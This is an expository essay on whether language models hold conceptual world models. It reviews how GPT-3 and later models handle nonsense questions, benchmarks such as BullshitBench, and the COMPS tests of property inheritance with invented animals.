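# Do language models have a conceptual model of the world? What their mistakes about objects and physical situations show

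## The argument from mistakes, and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about whether language models have a conceptual model of the world. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions. A conceptual world model is an internal account of what kinds of things exist, what properties they have and how they interact, which can be used in unfamiliar cases. Much of the disagreement concerns mistakes about ordinary things. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has, and the output was "The sun has one eye."

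GPT-3's answer has two possible explanations. The first is that GPT-3 had no account of the world in which the sun is a star and stars aren't the kind of thing that has eyes, so it could only produce a plausible-looking continuation of the text. The second is that the answer came from what people write and how Lacker asked the question. People rarely write that the sun has no eyes, and a series of sensible questions with confident answers makes another confident answer likely.

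GPT-3 is long out of date, but the dispute continues. A 2026 essay in the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences still describes the abilities of language models as "jagged", and Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that they have no stable representation of the common ground people rely on in conversation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) sets out the two camps in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, attribute more of the models' abilities to approximate retrieval from memorised text. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model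 trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How a language model produces an answer

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the standard design of a language model. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The model then uses the last vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

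Training adjusts the numbers that control this computation. At each position in the training text, the training program calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then changes the numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

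Knowledge of the world, such as facts about cups or the sun, lowers the penalty only where it helps to predict what people wrote. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024), a lecture by a computer scientist at MIT, gives a reason to expect that it often helps. The situations writers describe change by rules of physics and social life, not rules of grammar. Working out what situation the text describes and what could happen in it next is a reliable way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only fully reliable way. Whether training produces that method or simpler ones is a separate question.

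Developers usually train the model further on examples of people following instructions well, and then often use reinforcement learning, with a prediction of human preferences as the reward. The GPT-3 that Lacker used had no special training in answering questions, so he had to start each session with a few sample questions and answers to show it the format.

The system writes an answer by choosing tokens based on their probabilities, which it can do in several ways. Suppose that after the words "The sun has" a model gives "one" a probability of 0.40 and "no" a probability of 0.35, and spreads the rest over other tokens. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, "one". Ordinary random sampling writes "no" in about a third of attempts. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes how strongly the system favors the more probable tokens. The system divides each token's raw score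 by τ before it converts the scores into probabilities, so a lower τ widens the gaps between probabilities and a higher τ narrows them. At τ = 0.5, "one" becomes 1.31 times as likely as "no", up from 1.14 times at τ = 1, and at τ = 2 the ratio drops to 1.07. Two other methods exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws from the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

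Once the system has picked "one", the model has to continue a text that includes that word, and "eye" follows naturally. The printed answer is therefore only one of those the model could have produced, and the right answer may have been almost as probable. A different prompt would have changed the probabilities from the start. Chang and Bergen suggest that many errors of language models come from applying patterns in text too broadly or too narrowly. The answer that the sun has one eye looks like a pattern applied too broadly, because questions of the form "How many eyes does X have?" are nearly always answered with a number.

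### Concepts and typed objects

A concept is stored knowledge of a kind of thing. It lets whoever has it recognise members of the kind and infer things about a new member just from knowing that it belongs to the kind. For example, a person who has the concept of a cup and hears that an odd-looking object in a museum is a cup can infer that it once held drink.

A typed object is an object represented as a member of a kind, which determines the properties and events that make sense for it. The word "typed" comes from programming, where a variable's type determines which operations a program may perform on it. A typed entry for a cup might contain the following.

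| Part of the entry | Content for a cup |
|---|---|
| Kind | A drinking vessel, which is a kind of open container, which is a kind of manufactured object |
| Parts | Base, wall, rim, usually a handle |
| Properties | Solid, hollow, open at the top; has some weight, colour, material and capacity |
| Possible uses | Drinking, but also scooping flour, holding pencils, trapping a spider, drawing a circle |
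| Events that make sense | Filling, tipping, spilling, falling, breaking |
| Properties and events that make no sense | Having eyes, falling asleep, getting married, being divisible by three |

The last row distinguishes a typed entry from a list of facts. "The cup is full" is false of an empty cup, but it describes a state a cup can be in. A type violation is a statement or question that gives a thing a property its type can't have, such as "The cup is asleep" or the question about the sun's eyes.

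A system need not store most of the table under "cup". In *The Next Decade in AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2020) gives the example of a tea kettle. With the lid on, the water can ordinarily come out only through the spout. A system could store that as a fact about kettles, but Marcus would rather it derive the fact from general principles about containers, objects and liquids, some of which he had worked out with Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue. One principle defines a closed container as an object, or set of objects, that completely surrounds an internal cavity. A system with such principles could reason about a kettle of unfamiliar shape. Similarly, nobody has to learn separately that a cup will trap a spider, because this follows from the cup being hollow, open on one side and solid elsewhere. The knowledge also has to allow for exceptions, since a cup without a handle is still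 a cup.

Both sides of the dispute accept that a neural network contains no table like this one, but they disagree about what could take its place. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus complains that one cannot point to a place in a language model that stores everything it has about a given person, or to the procedure that updates the entry. Andreas agrees that a network has nowhere to put a neat diagram of objects and relations, but asks whether its vectors carry the same information implicitly. If a conceptual model must be an explicit data structure, the design of a language model is nearly enough to show that it lacks one, without any evidence from mistakes. The mistakes matter only if an implicit representation could count, meaning a pattern of activity inside the model that carries information about something and that the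 model uses.

### From lookup table to simulator

The idea that a mind contains a model of its surroundings is older than AI research. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in the 1940s that people carry "small-scale models" of reality and use them to anticipate events. Mitchell quotes three recent definitions of "world model" and finds that they share the idea of an internal model that captures causes in a compressed form, not merely a large set of statistical associations, and that its owner can use without too much work. Many kinds of model could fit this description. Mitchell also explains a scheme by Andreas, who sorts them by the questions each can answer, using the solar system as his running example.

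A lookup table ranks lowest. It holds fixed answers to fixed questions and cannot answer any others. Worden describes a calculator that works this way, using a huge unstructured list of multiplication facts. Even if it passed 120 tests in a row, that would give no assurance that it could multiply the next pair of numbers correctly.

A static map does better, because a reader can use a chart of the planets' sizes and distances to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is. But the chart doesn't show where the planets will be in three weeks. Predicting that requires an orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. An orrery can predict the next eclipse, but its builder has fixed the orbits, so it cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. Only a simulator that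 computes the gravitational forces can handle arbitrary changes like that, and it needs far more computation and a more detailed description of the starting conditions.

The same scale applies to a cup. A lookup table might contain the sentence "cups hold tea". A map would link cups to containers, materials and typical sizes. Something like an orrery could show a cup filling, tipping and emptying. A simulator could show that tea in a cup with a hole halfway up its wall drains to the level of the hole and then stops.

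Andreas concludes that being a model is a matter of degree. In 2024, Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries, and thought they moved up the scale when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. A few months later, Mitchell saw little evidence of detailed causal simulation. In the abstract of *Language Models as World Models?* (2025), Andreas grants that part of the dispute is about words and adds that the most important questions are empirical.

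For the empirical part, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can use. Take a state of the world *w*, say a kitchen with a full cup on the table. Someone describes it, which yields a text α(*w*). The network reads the text and reaches some internal activity *f*(α(*w*)). Now let *g* be a simple function that reads a description off that activity, and let φ be a simple summary of the world, such as whether the cup is full. The network contains a world model, in this sense, if

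*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

holds to a good approximation across the relevant states of the world. Both *g* and φ have to be simple, since a sufficiently complicated *g* could do all the work itself. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same summary straight from the input, or from the output. They also want evidence that the network uses the information, so that changing the internal activity changes the output in the way the model predicts.

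Their definition concerns what is inside a system, so accuracy alone never satisfies it. For example, a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table is perfectly accurate but has no model of the game. The definition also allows for a *local* world model, which works in some situations but not others. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system.

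Marcus asks for more, a cognitive model that contains at least a set of entities, their properties, and information about times and events. Someone who hears that a bookshelf is empty, and that a friend then put two books on it and later added one more, ends up representing a shelf with three books. The 2025 essay describes such models as "persistent, stable, updatable" and compares them to a physics engine, the part of a video game that keeps track of where things are and how they move. A cognitive model represents a single situation, whereas the table above describes cups in general. The two depend on each other. To follow what happens to a particular cup when somebody knocks it over, a system needs a record of that cup and general knowledge of what tipping does to open containers.

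Engineers who build robots and game-playing programs use "world model" more narrowly. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as a component that predicts how an environment will change given an agent's actions. Marcus doubts that such a predictor is enough, because it doesn't have to represent any lasting entities.

### The argument and its rival

With these terms in place, the argument from mistakes has three steps:

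1. Language models fail simple questions about categories, properties and physical events.
2. A system with a conceptual world model would not fail in this way.
3. So language models have no conceptual world model.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 2 needs some care, because people have concepts and still make mistakes. Its defenders mean a particular pattern of failure, which Marcus calls "pointillistic". A system succeeds on many cases and then fails unpredictably on others that seem no different. The 2025 essay gives an example from chess. ChatGPT explained correctly that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. Marcus reasons that a player who had understood the rule would also follow it in play. Defenders also explain how a system without a world model could do so well the rest of the time. It could rely on many narrow rules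 that each work in some cases and together cover most of the familiar ones. Mitchell discusses this idea as a "bag of heuristics" in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

The rival view has two independent parts. The first is that text misrepresents the world. People write down what is surprising or useful and leave out what every reader knows, a gap called reporting bias. Marcus, citing the AI researcher Doug Lenat, concedes that writers omit common sense because their readers already have it. A system that learned from such text could have a good scheme of kinds and properties with wrong or missing entries, much as a careful reader of a bad atlas ends up with false beliefs about rivers. This part accepts premise 1 and attacks premise 2, since a system with a conceptual world model would fail in just this way if its information were poor.

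Omissions in text do not excuse every mistake. A conceptual world model is supposed to let a language model infer facts that nobody wrote down. Writers may never mention that the sun lacks eyes, but they often write that the sun is a ball of hot gas and that eyes belong to animals, which together imply it. Omissions do not explain the chess example either, because the rules of chess are widely published.

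According to the other part, a test may fail to reveal what a model represents. The wording of a question, the examples before it and the sampling method all affect the output. Lacker warned that GPT-3's behaviour "can change drastically with different prompts", and the prompt that produced the answer about the sun's eye contained no example of a nonsense question. On this view, the chess example shows that explaining a rule and tracking a board over many moves are different tasks, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at the other.

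Which premise this objection challenges depends on what "fail" means. If it means giving a wrong answer to one version of a question, premise 1 is plainly true, but premise 2 is doubtful, because a system could represent the right answer and still not produce it that time. If it means being unable to answer any fair version of the question, premise 2 is much more plausible, but premise 1 is hard to establish, because somebody would have to try the other versions. The argument has to use the same meaning throughout. Marcus and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander have argued in public over whether mistakes can support the argument's conclusion.

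Premise 2 also has a weakness that does not depend on bad data or bad questions. Li and colleagues point out that a network may combine a real but partial world model with miscellaneous heuristics. Such a system would sometimes fail in the way Marcus describes, whenever the heuristics overrode the world model or the question fell outside its range. The mistakes would then be evidence only against a complete and reliable world model, which is a much weaker claim than conclusion 3.

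A single wrong answer is consistent with all of these explanations, but they predict different patterns over many answers. If models have no conceptual world model, they should keep making errors when questions are reworded, even where text supplies everything needed to work out the answer. If the text causes the errors, they should be most common on subjects that writers leave out or describe one-sidedly, and less common when the prompt states the missing fact. If the test causes them, asking a clearer question or letting the model reason should remove them without adding any information about the world.

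## Nonsense questions as a test of whether a model knows what kind of thing it is discussing

The question "How many eyes does the sun have?" contains a type violation, so no measurement could settle it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, separate such cases from events that are merely impossible. Physics prevents anyone from baking a cake inside a freezer, but a reader can picture somebody trying it, whereas baking a cake inside a sigh is what they call "inconceivable", because nobody could even attempt it. They asked 149 people to sort short descriptions into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense, and the answers were highly consistent. When other participants rated how likely the events were, they put both impossible and inconceivable events at the bottom of the scale, with no measurable difference between them. People therefore seem to use more than likelihood to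 tell the two apart.

Hu and colleagues consider one explanation from programming, where a program with types can check whether an operation suits the kind of data it has received and stop with an error if it doesn't. If people do something similar, they object to the question "How many eyes does the sun have?" before they start looking for a number. A system that answers "one" has apparently skipped the check or has no types to check against. Nonsense questions are also useful as a test because a system is less likely to have memorised answers to them than to ordinary questions.

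But people do not always object to odd statements. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) tested 200 sentences from five collections of implausible or deviant sentences. Raters judged only 45.5% of them to be pure nonsense, and that fell to 24.5% after they read a short context written by a language model. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" made sense to them when the context described lightning flashes that made the objects in a painting appear to run. A serious answer to a strange question is weaker evidence against a model if the answer supplies an interpretation like this one.

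### Lacker's and Hofstadter's questions

The five sample questions in Lacker's prompt were factual, mostly about American presidents. He then asked how many eyes various things have. GPT-3 answered two for a giraffe, two for Lacker's foot, eight for a spider, and one each for the sun and a blade of grass. The answers for the giraffe and the spider are right. The other three are wrong whether the questions are nonsense or the correct answer is "none", and nothing in them suggests a joke or a metaphor.

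In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, and it answered them as if they made sense. It said that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said it did. He concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but did not quite know how to call a question nonsense or admit ignorance. GPT-3 also answered questions that took something false for granted, naming Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. Countries can have presidents, so catching this error requires knowing history rather than knowing what kind of thing a country is.

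The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew a much stronger conclusion in The Economist in 2022. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he wrote that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". He and his colleague David Bender had put similar questions to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they asked instead about moving Egypt across the bridge, it answered October 13, 2017. It also wrote that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt dropped on the Andromeda galaxy would break it into an infinite number of parts. Hofstadter explained that GPT-3 had no text about dropping things on galaxies, so it babbled, with no sense that it was babbling.

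The questions do not all test the same thing. The one about the eggs is a type violation. Another asked how many parts a violin will break into if a jelly bean lands on it, which is a meaningful question about physics but falsely presupposes that the violin will break. GPT-3 answered four. A third asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, which arguably has an answer, since a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015. A model could fail all of them because it has no concepts, or because it never challenges a question, whatever is wrong with it.

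Hofstadter has since changed his mind about deep learning more generally (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*), but his 2022 argument does not depend on whether he still holds it.

### The "yo be real" prompt

Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, had already replied to Lacker in 2020 that the prompt was at fault. He wrote a new opening that described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two examples of nonsense questions. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Arram Sabeti tried this prompt on the question about bonks in a quoit, and the small change was enough to put the objection ahead. The first token of "yo be real" had a probability of 36%, and the next most likely token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

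Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with more examples of both kinds, set GPT-3 to always choose the most probable token, and asked 51 questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Correctly sorted as sensible or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | How many Pizza Huts are there in California? | 8 of 10 |
| About physically impossible events | Can a human swallow an elephant whole? | 6 of 6 |
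| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Random characters or invented words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 4 of 4 |
| Real words that form no meaning | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 |
| Category errors | How many kidneys does a pencil have? | 5 of 6 |

The category errors matter most here, because they ask for a property that the kind of thing in question can't have. GPT-3 rejected questions about the eyes of a foot, the weight of red and the capital of Ninety, but answered that a chicken has two eyes and a cow two kidneys. The form of the question therefore can't explain why it rejected some and answered others. It missed only one category error, a question about the volume of a square, and people make that mistake too.

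GPT-3 also rejected sensible questions. It first called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense, apparently because both of the prompt's examples that began with "how" were nonsense. After Sabeti added two sensible "how" questions to the prompt, GPT-3 no longer made this error, and the table counts its answer as correct. The table leaves out another test, in which he reworded the prompt's nonsense examples into sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?" It seems to have learned, in part, to reject questions about Hawaii, rainbows and pianos.

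In 2022 others applied the same method to Hofstadter's questions. A paper by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski used a prompt that introduced a bot that replies "Nonsense" to nonsense, according to slides published by the National Academies. GPT-3 then gave that reply to the questions about the Channel and the Golden Gate Bridge. A LessWrong user called rictic reported similar success with the reply "yo be real".

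Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, since "yo be real" doesn't have to mean "nonsense". People may also say it to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. Davis (2022) therefore offered GPT-3 three options: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. His prompt gave one example of each.

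Nearly all of Davis's questions were meaningful, so his test mostly measured how often GPT-3 mistook a meaningful question for nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. These questions are easy for anyone who knows what a city or a tomato is, but people seldom write about such things. GPT-3 answered seven questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged that it sorted questions into the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and noted that the sample was very small.

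### How much the hint helps

The "yo be real" prompt supplies something to write after a nonsense question, and it also makes nonsense questions likely. In the online debate, a defender of Hofstadter's conclusion argued that the second effect makes the test far too easy. The argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability:

odds after reading the question = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

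The odds are the probability that a question is nonsense divided by the probability that it is sensible. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the question's features are among nonsense questions than among sensible ones.

Sincere nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Reaching an 80% probability of nonsense, or odds of 4 to 1, then requires evidence in the question that is 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000, times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it makes sense. If the hint raises the starting probability to 1 in 3, or odds of 1 to 2, the evidence needs to be only 8 times more likely.

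A system that has the concept of a fried egg should be able to tell without a warning that "What do fried eggs eat?" is a nonsense question, because there is almost no sensible reason to ask it. Similarly, a student who knows the subject can spot a trick exam question without a warning, while one who doesn't will usually assume the question is fair and guess.

"Obama" and "prime number" come from subjects that writers rarely combine. If such pairings occur in 40% of nonsense questions and 5% of sensible ones, that cue alone provides a factor of 8, and a program could use it without any information about what a president or a number is.

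In Sabeti's test, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 7 of 36 sensible ones, so the reply was about five times as common for nonsense. Excluding the unknowable questions raises the ratio to about twelve. With a ratio of five, the reply would raise the probability that a question is nonsense from 1 in 3 to about 70%, but from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 2,000. GPT-3's measured ability to detect nonsense was therefore about what word cues could provide, though a test with 51 questions was too small to demonstrate a ratio in the thousands.

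The starting probabilities in this argument are guesses. The argument also treats recognising nonsense and objecting to it as the same thing, but GPT-3 was trained to predict the next words. If the person answering plays along in nine out of ten transcripts like Lacker's, then playing along is the better prediction, even if GPT-3 represents the question as certainly nonsense. Hofstadter's defender replied that people normally do object to nonsense, so a good predictor of people should too. This is plausible for conversation in general, but less clear for a transcript that opens with five straight answers to quiz questions, and nobody in the debate checked how such transcripts usually continue.

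Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no concepts therefore does not follow from its answers. Sabeti remarked that a prompt can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, and GPT-3 distinguished the eyes of a foot from the eyes of a chicken once the prompt allowed it to. But the success of "yo be real" does not prove that GPT-3 had concepts either, because word cues and unfamiliarity seem to have caused the false alarms about Hawaii and hot dog stands. Critics can still say that GPT-3 did not apply type knowledge reliably, with or without a hint, while defenders can say that it contained some information for separating type violations from similar sensible questions, which its ordinary answers did not reveal.

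Hu and colleagues tested five language models without using questions or hints. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to different endings of the same phrase, such as baking a cake inside "an oven", "a freezer" or "a sigh". The models came from the GPT-2 family, which preceded GPT-3, and the later Llama 3 family. Their probabilities clearly separated inconceivable endings from impossible ones, but the probabilities from a strong comparison model without a neural network did not. In another model that the researchers examined during training, this distinction appeared earlier than the one between impossible and improbable events.

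This is better evidence for types than the "yo be real" replies, because it doesn't depend on whether a model objects. However, the inconceivable endings were all abstract or non-physical nouns used where a physical thing was needed, so a coarse division between concrete and abstract nouns might explain the result. That is a type distinction, but a model could have it and still lack most of what people know about cups or eggs. The result also doesn't show whether a model treats a type violation as a different kind of error or only as an even less probable string of words.

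### Models of 2025 and 2026 without a hint

Lacker's and Hofstadter's questions are no longer a good test, because people have discussed them online for years, often alongside the right reply. Newer tests use fresh questions and don't warn the model that they are nonsense. *BSBench* (2025) put 40 impossible questions to several models and found their performance far from perfect. A larger test, BullshitBench v2 by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. One, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the variance in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

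Three language models grade each response to a nonsense question as clear pushback, partial recognition of the nonsense, or acceptance of it. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, published results in early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and setting. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
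| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 2% |

A model that does not clearly reject a nonsense question may still partly challenge it. The project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, recorded 34 clear rejections, 39 partial challenges and 27 acceptances for GPT-5.5 chat in May 2026.

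Differences in what the models know about kinds of things probably don't explain the gaps in these scores. DeepSeek V3.2 and o3 are capable models that can explain what a font is and what earnings are. Anthropic's own models improved from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Arena suggests that high scores come from specific training choices more than from size or reasoning. Training a model to challenge bad questions probably makes it use information it already had, rather than teaching it what thousands of kinds of things are, although Arena's data can't establish this.

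*BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' critique of the test, gives direct evidence that a model can notice a problem with a question without objecting to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked about something called "Fiduciary Intensity", wrote that this is not a standard legal term and then invented a way to score it. All three graders gave the response zero. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194 of 3,242 failed responses, or 6%, so most failures contain no explicit sign that the model noticed anything wrong. Moving those 194 responses up to the middle grade would hardly change the developers' averages.

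Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, does not reliably help. Ashita Orbis compared the same model at different reasoning levels in 25 cases and counted 8 improvements, 11 declines and 6 with little change. Part of the decline may come from the grading. Reasoning made most models outside the Claude family write longer answers, and the graders mark a response down when its answer outweighs its objection to the question. But *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 other datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively, also found that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

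BullshitBench v2 contains no sensible questions, so a program that replied "yo be real" to everything would get a perfect score. Davis's objection to the GPT-3 results, that a test of this kind has to count false alarms, applies here too. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) counted false alarms for five small open models, using 1,000 questions that people had asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of the questions had a false presupposition. When the prompt told a model to check the premises, the model wrongly challenged 57% of the sound questions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking of presuppositions makes ordinary question answering worse.

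Wagner also compared several signals that might reveal a false presupposition. Each signal was scored by how often it ranks a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, which means they were about equally confident on both kinds of question. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored between 0.43 and 0.67. A program that used only which words occurred in the question scored 0.59. The same kind of program had scored 0.87 on an older test, whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, so word cues alone can identify many nonsense questions when the test's author has picked them.

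Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on the Reddit questions. The internal activity contained more information about false premises than any of the models' answers did, even when Wagner asked about the premise directly. When Wagner used a probe to choose which questions got the instruction to check premises, the share of justified challenges tripled. These models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

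## Category membership and the properties that follow from it

Someone who hears only that Luna is a cat can infer that Luna has a tail, can meow and is a mammal. Psychologists call this property inheritance, meaning that a thing has a property because its kind has it. Kinds also inherit properties from broader kinds. Dogs can breathe, for example, because animals can. Linguists call the broader term a hypernym, so "animal" is a hypernym of "dog". Hu and colleagues may have detected only a distinction between physical and abstract things, and a model that made only that distinction could not make these inferences.

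Property inheritance helps to distinguish representing categories from learning which words occur together. "Robin" and "fly" often occur in the same texts, so a language model could give "A robin can fly" a high probability without representing robins as a kind of anything. An invented word like "wug" has no such association with "fly". If a model is given the sentence "A wug is a robin" and then treats wugs as able to fly, it may have applied what is true of robins to wugs. But the word "robin" in the prompt could also have made "fly" more likely by itself. A stricter test adds a second invented animal, of a kind that can't fly, so that the model has to keep track of which animal belongs to which kind.

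### Early tests on BERT

Researchers ran some of the first tests of category membership on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *What BERT is not* (2019), the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger compared "bird" and "tree" as endings for "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". BERT was good at finding the hypernyms of nouns, the broader categories they belong to, according to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023). But it was not very sensitive to the word "not". A system that linked "robin" with "bird" only because the words often appear together would behave similarly.

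Ettinger took these sentences from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues measured people's N400, a brain response that depends on how expected a word is. By this measure, people expected the true ending more in affirmative sentences, but in negative sentences they still expected "bird" more. They presumably understood "not", so a measure of immediate expectation can miss something that a person knows. The negative sentences also do little to narrow down the next word, since almost any noun truthfully completes "A robin is not a". *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) questions whether the test can measure BERT's ability to draw logical conclusions from negation.

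If BERT represents robins as birds, it should consistently give right answers to questions that depend on that fact. Ravichander and colleagues tested this consistency in 2020 and found that BERT's success on hypernym questions, such as what kind of thing a robin is, did not reflect a systematic understanding, according to *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024). BERT's vectors nevertheless contained a good deal of information about categories. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2021 Limisiewicz and Mareček used only about twenty dimensions of those vectors to predict accurately how deep each word sits in WordNet, a large hand-built hierarchy of concepts.

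### COMPS and the invented animals

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) is a much larger test that separates knowledge of familiar animals from inferences about new ones. It starts from a list of properties that 123 people wrote down for 638 everyday concepts. People leave out obvious properties even when a researcher asks for them, and the participants mentioned breathing for only 6 of 152 animals. Misra and colleagues filled such gaps by hand for 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

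They then paired concepts that have a property with concepts that lack it. For the property of having stripes, for example, they paired the zebra with four other animals:

- the horse, a close relative in WordNet
- the deer, which shares many properties with the zebra
- the giraffe, whose name occurs in similar texts
- the bat, chosen at random.

This produced 49,280 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the log-probability of the same property phrase after two different openings:

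log *p*(can fly | A robin) and log *p*(can fly | A penguin)

A model scored a point if the first value was higher, so guessing would score 50%. Because the phrase stays the same, how common it is doesn't affect the comparison. Misra and colleagues tested 22 models with 11 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models included versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the largest was GPT-J.

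The next stage used 13,888 pairs about animals and introduced an invented word. The researchers gave the model "A wug is a robin" or "A wug is a penguin", followed by the conclusion that a wug can fly. In the last stage, they gave it sentences about both animals, such as "A wug is a robin" and "A dax is a penguin", and compared the conclusions that the wug can fly and that the dax can fly. The penguin sentence is a distractor, since it has no bearing on what wugs can do, and it came either before the robin sentence or between the robin sentence and the conclusion.

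GPT-J's scores for an item about having hooves show what happened at each stage. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means the phrase is more probable.

| Stage | What the model reads first | Score for the horse | Score for the dog | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar animals | Nothing | −3.829 | −4.963 | Right |
| Invented word | A fep is a horse, or a fep is a dog | −2.153 | −3.392 | Right |
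| Distractor first | A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. | −2.919 | −2.895 | Narrowly wrong |
| Distractor in between | A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. | −3.616 | −3.092 | Wrong |

GPT-J favoured the horse by 1.13 when the text was about the familiar animals, and by 1.24 when "fep" replaced them. When the text included both animals, GPT-J favoured the dog. That margin grew from 0.02 to 0.52 when the sentence about the dog came last, although the facts were the same in both orders.

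The averages for all 22 models follow a similar pattern.

| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar concepts | 68.4% |
| Familiar concepts, animals only | 67.1% |
| Invented word | 68.9% |
| Invented word, distractor first | 59.2% |
| Invented word, distractor in between | 47.2% |

The models' knowledge of familiar concepts was coarse. They easily identified the mammal when the choice was between a lion and tea, but had more trouble with a walrus and a shark. Accuracy was up to 25 points lower on pairs of similar concepts than on random pairs. GPT-J had the best score on similar pairs, 76%, only slightly better than the worst model's 71% on random pairs. When Misra and colleagues required a model to choose correctly against all four alternatives, GPT-J succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

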